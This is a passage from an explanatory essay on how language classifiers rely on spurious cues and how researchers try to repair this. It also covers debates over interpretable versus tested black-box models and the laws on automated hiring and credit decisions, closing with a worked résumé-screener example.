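where p comes from the main model and b from the cue-only model. The loss depends on the combined probability, but only the main model's parameters change, and the developer later uses the main model alone.

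In the hundred-item example, the cue-only model gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer that "not" indicates, which is right 90 times. If the main model gives both answers 0.5, the combined probabilities equal the cue-only model's and the average penalty is 0.33. If the main model also learns the cue and answers with 0.9, the combined probability of the right answer becomes 0.99 on the 90 items and 0.01 on the other ten, and the average penalty rises to 0.45. The main model can lower the average penalty only by learning something the cue does not provide.

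Multiplying predictions in a product of experts is justified only if, among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the input. To test this, Clark and colleagues gave each MultiNLI hypothesis an added token that matched the label 80% of the time, then tested the models on items with random tokens. An ordinary model scored 69%, one trained with product of experts scored 76%, and one trained only on random tokens scored 79%.

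In another version, a second token indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model was biased against the label it suggested, giving that label an average probability of 22.5% instead of 33%. The main model had learned to offset the cue-only model's mistakes, a correction that was no longer needed once the cue-only model was removed. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue-only model on each example largely fixed this bias and raised accuracy from 72% to 76%.

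Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, where shared words mislead, from 62% to 68%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items by about one point. Giving less weight to examples that the cue-only model got right raised accuracy on HANS slightly more, to 69%. Clark and colleagues noticed that results varied widely between runs.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes the need to name the cue. It replaces the cue-only model with a weak model trained on the whole input, which should pick up mainly the easy patterns. However, the developer doesn't learn which patterns those were, and the method also discounts examples that the weak model got right for good reasons.

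### Training for the worst group

Another approach divides the training examples into groups, such as contradictions with and without "not", and chooses the parameters that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples, rather than the penalty on the worst group. In the hundred-item example, the cue-only model has a penalty of 2.3 on the ten exceptions. Guessing has a penalty of 0.69 on every item, so it would be better by the worst-group standard.

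Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training a large network to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group fails without a further change. The network can memorise every training example, which brings the loss of all groups close to zero and leaves nothing to correct, but it may still fail on new examples from the small groups. Stopping training early or penalising large parameters more strongly limited the memorising. Either change improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 10 to 40 percentage points on a natural language inference task and two image tasks.

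### Retraining only the last layer

In a classifier such as BERT, the earlier layers turn a text into a list of numbers, and the last layer scores each label with a weighted sum of those numbers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes keeping the earlier layers and retraining only the last layer's weights, on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This can work only if ordinary training has already taught the earlier layers what the task requires. When it works, it supports the conclusion McCoy and colleagues drew from HANS, that a model can have the right information and not use it.

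Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data. It could improve worst-group accuracy, but the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious cues.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares these repairs on BERT and introduces another, which weakens the cue inside the model. A small model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right, which probably fit the shortcut, and those it gets wrong. The repair then mixes BERT's internal numbers for an example the small model got right with those for an example it got wrong that has the same label. The second example makes up at most half of the mix. The table shows accuracy on two tasks. The last column covers the comments where the usual cues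 for toxicity mislead.

| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS | Toxic comments, all | Toxic comments, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 83.8% | 69.6% |
| Weak model instead of a named cue | 83.8% | 71.8% | 83.1% | 67.9% |
| Worst-group training | 84.3% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Last layer only | 84.4% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 69.8% |
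| Mixing examples | 84.6% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

Every repair improved scores on examples where the shortcut fails and lowered them by up to about three points elsewhere. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because a cue that predicts the label raises the score on data from the same source. Training with product of experts on MultiNLI took six hours, compared with four for ordinary training, while retraining the last layer added almost no training time.

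Korakakis and colleagues also trained probes to detect word overlap from the models' activations. Overlap was easier to detect after most of the repairs, especially product of experts, than after ordinary training. A model may need to represent overlap to avoid relying on it, so this doesn't mean the repairs failed. But the activations still encode the cue, and later fine-tuning could make the model rely on it again.

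### One set of rules for finding and repairing cues

Most of these repairs require someone to know the cue or label the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this work with UNMASK, a program that writes suspected patterns as short pieces of code. GPT-4o generated 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples, and 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and faulty code. One pattern checks whether the two sentences in an example share more than half of the shorter one's words.

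The program keeps a pattern only if it multiplies the odds of some label by at least 1.5, and if the result holds in a separate part of the data. It then ranks the remaining patterns by strength, frequency and precision, and selects ten. GPT-4o then rewrites examples so that the rule returns false but the correct label stays the same, which a second language model checks independently. The effect of a pattern is

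Δp = average of (p after the edit − p before the edit)

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern predicts. The classifier counts as using the pattern if p falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. Removing shared words lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negations lowered its probability of contradiction by 8.

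Only one pattern, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, failed this test in both BERT and RoBERTa. It had the strongest correlation in the data, with ten times the odds of contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. But BERT may well have used this pattern too. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed, and the test had only 27 examples.

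A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. But the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern.

The 13 film-review patterns that the program could test were words such as "excellent" and "worst", and none of them significantly affected BERT. Because the edits had to preserve the verdict, this suggests that BERT could judge a review without those particular words. The result is also a useful check on the method, since sentiment words are legitimate evidence and a program that flagged them as faults would do harm.

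The rules can then sort the training data into groups without human labelling. The table shows accuracy on the misleading HANS items before and after repair with product of experts, averaged over three runs.

| Shortcut | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 9.5% | 54.3% | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 36.4% |
| Constituent | 5.3% | 29.0% | 40.7% | 52.0% |

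BERT improved on overlap, as one would expect if it had been using shared words. The repaired models still got more than 97% of the entailments right, so they were not just guessing. But the 54.3% result has a standard deviation of 19 points across the three runs, so a developer who repairs one model can't count on a similar one. On the other two shortcuts, the repaired BERT was still wrong most of the time.

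Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules to retrain BERT's last layer on a collection of online comments. They measured accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight identities, which made 16 groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. They compare the 71.8% with 70.1% in earlier research that used groups labelled by hand. Automatic rules may therefore be able to replace much of that labelling, though the two figures come from different studies. The rules covered every identity except "male" and "female".

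Some of the rules are doubtful. The one with the largest effect detects insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which help make a comment toxic. Repair can also lead a filter to hide fewer harmless comments but let more abuse through. With product of experts, UNMASK's rules made BERT more accurate than a plain list of correlated words did on harmless comments about all eight identities, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight.

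The best method also depends on the task. Retraining the last layer worked best on the comments, but on NLI it lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by 3.4 points with no offsetting benefit. Korakakis and colleagues got better results with it on NLI, perhaps because they defined the groups differently. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the removal test on repaired BERT models, the average effect of the cues had shrunk by 52 to 62%, so the models still relied on them considerably.

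UNMASK costs about $10 in fees for a full search and set of edits. It can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, so it misses differences of topic and style.

### Word vectors that kept their bias

A repair can eliminate the measured bias and leave most of the underlying information in place. To remove gender from a word vector v, a developer can find the direction u that separates words like "he" and "she", and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

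v′ = v − (v·u)u

After word vectors are debiased, "nurse" is no more similar to "she" than to "he", so a test that compares these similarities will detect no bias. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. "Nurse" might still be close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", for example. They could recover the bias from such distances, and concluded that the methods mostly hid it.

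A repair can seem to work while bias remains if a developer tests it with the same definition of bias that guided it. Gonen and Goldberg found that word embeddings still contained gender information after debiasing, though their result does not show that this information affects any decision. Feedback training improved what models wrote about races mentioned by name, but it did not reduce the covert prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured through dialect.

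### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

The easiest way to repair a hiring model is to instruct it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions on real IT résumés, changing only the names to signal race and gender. In a simple prompt, the instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

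The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The gap disappeared when these three models reasoned before answering. When the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, a gap returned in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One also appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers used for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across all settings, the largest gaps were about 12 points, and they always favoured Black and female applicants.

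Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models. They averaged each model's activations over synthetic prompts about Black people and about white people, and took the direction u from one average to the other. The edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is an activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 1 and 3 along u, then b is 2, and the edit moves every applicant to 2 in that direction. The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every word and in every layer. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5.

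The edit also helps explain an earlier result. Models had favoured anonymous résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The colleges could also differ in prestige, but the edit, which was built from separate prompts about race, greatly reduced this preference. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college.

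This repair, unlike the removal of gender from word vectors, passed a test on decisions. Some information about race may survive in other directions, and the researchers did not try to erase it all. They tested only Black and white, and male and female, applicants, mostly without detailed job descriptions. The edit lowered scores on the MMLU exam questions by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder version, which set the component along u to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. An employer that rents a model without access to its activations can't make such an edit and has to rely on instructions or on the provider.

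### Whether larger models need less repair

Pretraining reduces reliance on some shortcuts. When Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,700 original reviews, a simple word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 80% on original reviews to 51% on rewritten ones, while BERT's fell only from 87% to 82%. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, scored 74% on HANS without any repair, while BERT scored 52%. On the toxic comments, however, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was three points lower than BERT's. More pretraining may teach a model enough grammar to correct a shortcut based on shared words, but it can also strengthen the association between an identity and abuse.

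Repair also helped larger models. Korakakis and colleagues tested eight of them, up to a version of Google's T5 with three billion parameters. That model scored 79% on HANS after ordinary training and 85% after the repair that mixes examples. Across five tests, this repair added 5 to 7 points for every model, and the largest gained about as much as the rest.

GPT-4o still depended on familiar content in a test by Gui and Ji. It solved 85% of logic problems that agreed with common sense, but only 67% after the researchers rearranged the statements to contradict it. With meaningless strings in place of the names, it solved 78%. The logic was of the same kind each time, so the names must have influenced the answers. The difference shrank when the model wrote out its reasoning, and it solved 86.5% of the ordinary problems and 80% of the contradictory ones.

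Gui and Ji used this test as a repair. They had a language model replace the names in each problem with random letters, then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on 200 of the altered problems and their solutions. It scored 95% on ordinary problems and 88.5% on those that contradict common sense. The same model fine-tuned on unaltered problems scored 100% and 75%, and training on 90% of the dataset instead of 200 examples did not raise the 75%. The repair works because names don't matter in formal logic. It would not suit a task such as judging a job application, where much of the wording is legitimate evidence and someone would first have to decide which parts are not.

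## Whether to deploy a system whose basis is unknown

Repairs can reduce a model's reliance on the cues that developers know about, but the model may still rely on others. Anyone considering a language model for hiring, lending or medicine therefore has to decide without fully knowing what its answers are based on. Some researchers think important decisions require a model people can follow. Others think thorough testing is enough, as it is for many drugs.

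Two cases help test these positions. In the first, a model detects illness in X-rays partly from the word "portable" on the image, which describes the machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word often accompanies disease. The model scores well on test images from the same hospitals as its training images. The second is the lender's model described earlier, which becomes more accurate by lowering the scores of one ethnic group, although the lender is not allowed to use ethnicity as a reason.

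### Using only models that people can follow

The X-ray case is real. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites it in an argument for interpretable models, whose form is simple enough for people to follow. A short list of rules is one example. The argument has three premises:

1. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.
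2. In a high-stakes decision, people need to know the actual basis, so that they can find mistakes and take account of facts the model left out.
3. For most such decisions, an interpretable model can be about as accurate as a black box.

Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and suggests making this a legal requirement. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

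Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS chooses the list that minimises

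share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Short lists also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three answers.

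COMPAS also illustrates how an explanation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the COMPAS scores with a formula that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a formula could use race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS did not use it.

The first premise is correct, but it does not make explanations useless. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it. An approximate explanation can also reveal a fault, as it did for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. But someone approving a system wants to know whether it has any such fault, and showing that it has none requires much more.

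The third premise is less secure for language. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if published. Matching it with three rules therefore doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network. Rudin does report that more complex methods predict rearrest no better, and that methods for predicting failures in New York's electricity grid differed by at most 1%. But both tasks mostly use facts with a clear meaning, such as a person's age or a cable's inspection record, whereas a résumé is free text.

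The usual transparent model for text adds up a weight for each word. In the film-review experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, a classifier of this kind relied on incidental words far more than BERT did. The weights can also be hard to interpret. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability in Practice* that when several words occur together and predict an outcome, the model splits the weight among them, so each gets a small one. A less important word that appears alone may get a larger weight.

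An employer could compromise by using a language model to extract facts from each résumé, such as licences and years of experience, and then scoring those facts with published rules. The extraction would still be opaque, however, and the models that Roy and colleagues tested often failed to notice a missing qualification.

Where a good interpretable model exists, it helps in both test cases. A radiologist who saw the rule "if the image says 'portable', predict illness" would probably object to it. But Adebayo and colleagues found that people often miss a cue they aren't looking for, so Rudin is too confident in claiming that the cue would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable or even an explainable model. In the lending case, a readable rule would reveal the use of ethnicity, though perhaps not the use of a postcode that stands in for it. Seeing a rule also does not settle whether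 it is acceptable. The CORELS list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman with the same record, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a court should use it.

### Testing without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Some ethicists argue that it is just as acceptable to use a black-box system if researchers have tested it as carefully. They reason that in medicine, test results are often more reliable than explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had reasons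 to expect each of them to work.

If this is right, insisting on an interpretable model can lead to more deaths. Suppose a black box detects 95% of cancers and an interpretable model detects 90%. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, the interpretable model would miss 500 more.

That calculation assumes doctors use both models equally well. If they act on 90% of the black box's correct warnings but 98% of the interpretable model's, they will treat about 86% of the cancers when using the black box and 88% when using the interpretable model. A trial therefore has to measure patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

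A test on images from the same hospitals would not reveal the "portable" cue. Defenders of this position ask for more, including tests on several datasets, trials before use and monitoring afterwards. A trial in a hospital that uses portable machines for nearly everyone would probably expose the problem. But evidence about a model can go out of date faster than evidence about a drug. Aspirin works much the same way in every hospital, whereas the meaning of "portable" depends on equipment and habits that a hospital can change in a week.

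The same ethicists have a good reply to the case of the pneumonia model and the asthma patients. The model's predictions were right for patients who received the usual care, and the mistake would be to use those predictions to decide who needs care. They would approve a model only for the task researchers had tested it on, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular condition.

This argument doesn't apply to the lending case. A drug trial measures benefits to the patients who take the drug, but a credit score mainly serves the lender, while rejected applicants bear the harm. Scores may become more accurate simply because the lender is using the forbidden trait more effectively, so accuracy tests can't replace a test for discrimination.

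### Trusting a reliable process

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) turns the case for testing into a general theory called computational reliabilism. According to this theory, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the process that produces them is trustworthy most of the time. The evidence for reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Transparency can supplement this evidence but not replace it.

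Some critics doubt that transparency is enough, because the tool that explains an algorithm is usually another algorithm. If a heat map indicates that a skin-cancer model used a mole's colour, the doctor needs some reason to trust the heat map. This is a sound objection to explanation tools, many of which failed to find cues that researchers had planted. It hardly applies to a three-line list of rules, which needs no second program to explain it.

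Reliability also depends on where a system is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. By the same reasoning, the X-ray model's high score justifies trusting it only in hospitals that use portable machines the same way as those in the test. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work in new settings. People who know that the model uses the word "portable" can predict where it will fail, but if they know only its success rate, they have to test it in each new place.

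For the lending case, Durán and Jongsma's most useful distinction is between believing a result and acting on it. In their example, an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the warning and put safety first. Similarly, a lender could be justified in believing a credit score and still have no right to act on it.

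Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The lending case provides one. Durán and Jongsma want people to deliberate before they act on a result, but a loan officer who sees only a reliable score doesn't know that ethnicity lowered it and so has no reason to object.

### Pursuing the goals directly

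Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a general black-box problem. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If they can achieve those goals by other means, they should do so and not treat interpretability as a goal in itself.

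People need to know different things about a model. Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that a regulator may only need to know whether it works equally well for two groups, which doesn't require knowing the cause of each decision. A doctor, though, wants to know why the model made a particular prediction about a patient.

Krishnan's approach suits the lending case well. The lender can test for discrimination with paired applications, as the hiring audits did. For the X-ray model, a hospital can cover the word "portable" and run the images again. Both tests depend on someone suspecting the right feature. Testing the model in new hospitals can reveal a problem even if nobody suspects the word, but it may not identify the cause.

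Justifying a decision to one person is harder. Even if the lender's model shows no average difference between groups, that doesn't tell a rejected applicant what counted against her. To answer her, the lender could change one detail of her application at a time until the model approves the loan, and then tell her that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin warns that such answers have limits, because the smallest useful change may differ from person to person. One applicant can easily pay off $1,000, while another would find it easier to get a better-paid job.

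This disagreement is partly about the definition of "interpretability". Calderon and Reichart count testing a model on changed inputs or challenge sets as an interpretability method, because it gives some insight into how the model gets from input to output. On that broad definition, many of the alternatives to interpretability are forms of it. People still disagree about whether such tests are enough when nobody understands the model's internal workings.

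### Comparing machines with people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument in order to oppose it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
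3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

There is good evidence that people are opaque. A loan officer may form a favourable impression of a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later sincerely cite the applicant's finances as the reason for the decision. Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation of automated decisions. But they want such explanations to resemble the reasons people give each other, which are usually a few sentences about the most important factors, rather than a technical account of the system's internals.

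In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demand less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms. They attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

Machines may need more transparency than people even if people are just as opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards for algorithms in certain situations. One reason for a higher standard is scale. Suppose one recruiter in five dislikes a certain style of writing. An applicant who writes that way to ten employers, each with its own recruiter, has about a one-in-ten-million chance of meeting only recruiters who dislike it. If all ten employers use the same model, and one model in five marks that style down, the chance of being marked down by all ten is one in five.

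Another reason is cost. It is fair to require tests of software, such as paired applications, that would be impractical with a human recruiter.

Comparing the systems with people does not settle either case. A radiologist may be unable to explain a diagnosis fully, but knows that "portable" describes the machine. Human loan officers' reasoning is opaque too, but that has never made it acceptable for them to discriminate. Treating people and systems equally could just as well mean testing people more thoroughly, for example by having two recruiters assess some applications independently.

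### What the law requires

Legal duties can concern the outcome of a decision, its basis, or an organisation's account of it. Some laws combine these, and others concern only who makes the decision.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

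The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified that entitlement in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might meet this requirement, but supplying a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

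The ruling partly addresses Rudin's complaint that the GDPR did not clearly require explanations to be accurate, because a plausible story produced afterwards does not satisfy a duty to explain the principles actually applied.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for bias (Article 10), give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output (Article 13), make human oversight possible (Article 14) and achieve appropriate accuracy (Article 15). People significantly affected by a decision made using such a system have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86).

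These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for hiring and credit systems to December 2027 at the latest. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Such an agreement has no legal force until the EU adopts it, so an employer has to check the Official Journal for the exact dates and the articles they cover.

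In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or to offer them on request. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how each one counted against the applicant. The law makes no exception for opaque models. A lender that can't determine which factors lowered a score can't be sure of meeting this duty. Rejected job applicants have no comparable general right under federal law.

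Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also removes the requirement for impact assessments. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

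Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing and several other areas. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain how to request more information, such as the types and sources of personal data used. The rejected applicant can also ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

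The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply accept the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, though the rejected applicant has no matching right to learn them. Providing this information may be the hardest duty for an employer that uses a large language model, because the vendor may not know those factors either.

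The law has no general requirement to test for discrimination. Existing discrimination laws still apply, and a vendor can share the blame with an employer that used its product as intended. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. Tools that only summarise information for a person to review are exempt if they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exemption could matter because, in Rickman's study of care records, one model's summaries described men's and women's needs differently.

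| Law | Main duty | What it concerns | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, with human intervention in some cases | Who decides | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explain the principles actually applied | Account, which must match the basis | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Examine data for bias and ensure accuracy | Basis and outcome | Originally due August 2026; delay agreed politically in May |
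| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Inform the organisation using the system and allow human oversight | Account and who decides | As above |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Account | Originally due August 2026; any delay depends on the adopted text |
| US credit law | Give the specific main reasons for a refusal | Account, which must match the basis | In force |
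| US employment discrimination law | Do not use protected traits or cause unjustified disparities | Basis and outcome | In force |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notify applicants, describe the software's role and offer human review | Account to the applicant; basis for the reviewer | Due 1 January 2027 |

### A résumé screener

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year for customer-service jobs. It plans to have a language model score them all and recruiters read only the top 500. The model's vendor fine-tuned it on records of past employees to predict who would stay at least a year. Its predictions were right for 80% of the records held out from training.

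The model has two faults that nobody has noticed. It favours a résumé layout that a local college gives its students, and it relies on an outdated pattern. The college's graduates used to stay longer because they received a bonus after a year, but the employer has since ended it. The test records come from the same period as the training records, so they don't reveal the problem.

The model also lowers the scores of applicants who seem to have a disability, for example because they mention a deaf sports club. Disabled employees did leave slightly sooner on average, and probably will continue to. The pattern is accurate, but the employer is not allowed to reject a qualified applicant because of it.

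The table applies each position to this case. Its requirements go beyond what the authors wrote about hiring, because several of them wrote mainly about medicine.

| Position | Evidence before use | Evidence after use |
|---|---|---|
| Use interpretable models (Rudin) | A comparison with a short scoring rule on the same records, and a review of every factor in the rule | Regular checks that each factor still makes sense, such as after the bonus ends |
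| Test as in medicine | A trial with new applicants that compares the screener with recruiters, for this job only | Continued measurement of how long new employees stay and how well they work |
| Trust a reliable process (Durán and Jongsma) | Tests on recent applicants and reformatted résumés, results from similar employers, and expert judgement | A record of successes and failures, and recruiters who can depart from the scores |
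| Pursue the goals directly (Krishnan) | Pairs of applications that differ in one protected trait, and a way to give applicants accurate reasons | Selection rates for each group, and repeated paired tests after every update |
| Hold people and machines to the same standard (Zerilli and colleagues) | The same tests of accuracy and discrimination for recruiters and the screener | The same right to reasons and an appeal, whoever made the decision |

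Reformatting the résumés would reveal the dependence on layout within a day. A trial would also reveal its effect on predictions, but only after the new employees had been there for a year. Neither would reveal the disability problem, and a trial that measured only how long people stayed could even make the screener look better for rejecting disabled applicants. Paired applications would expose the problem if the evaluator included disability and chose signs of it that the model recognises. Reviewing a short scoring rule would also expose it, if the rule was accurate enough to replace the model.

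After deployment, the employer can't learn much about the screener's mistakes from the 500 applications its recruiters read. It could also have the recruiters assess a random 100 of the other 9,500 applications without seeing the scores. If they judged 20 of these applicants suitable for an interview, the best estimate would be that the screener had excluded about 1,900 suitable people, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from about 1,200 to 2,600. The recruiters may share some of the screener's biases, so this check can't replace the paired tests.

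The law would give a rejected deaf applicant only part of this information. In Colorado, from January 2027, the applicant would learn that software had scored the application and could ask for a person to review it, but the new law would not entitle them to learn that the sports club had lowered the score. In the EU, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would probably apply, because no person would have read the application. The employer would then have to explain the principles actually applied, but it would not know them without further tests.
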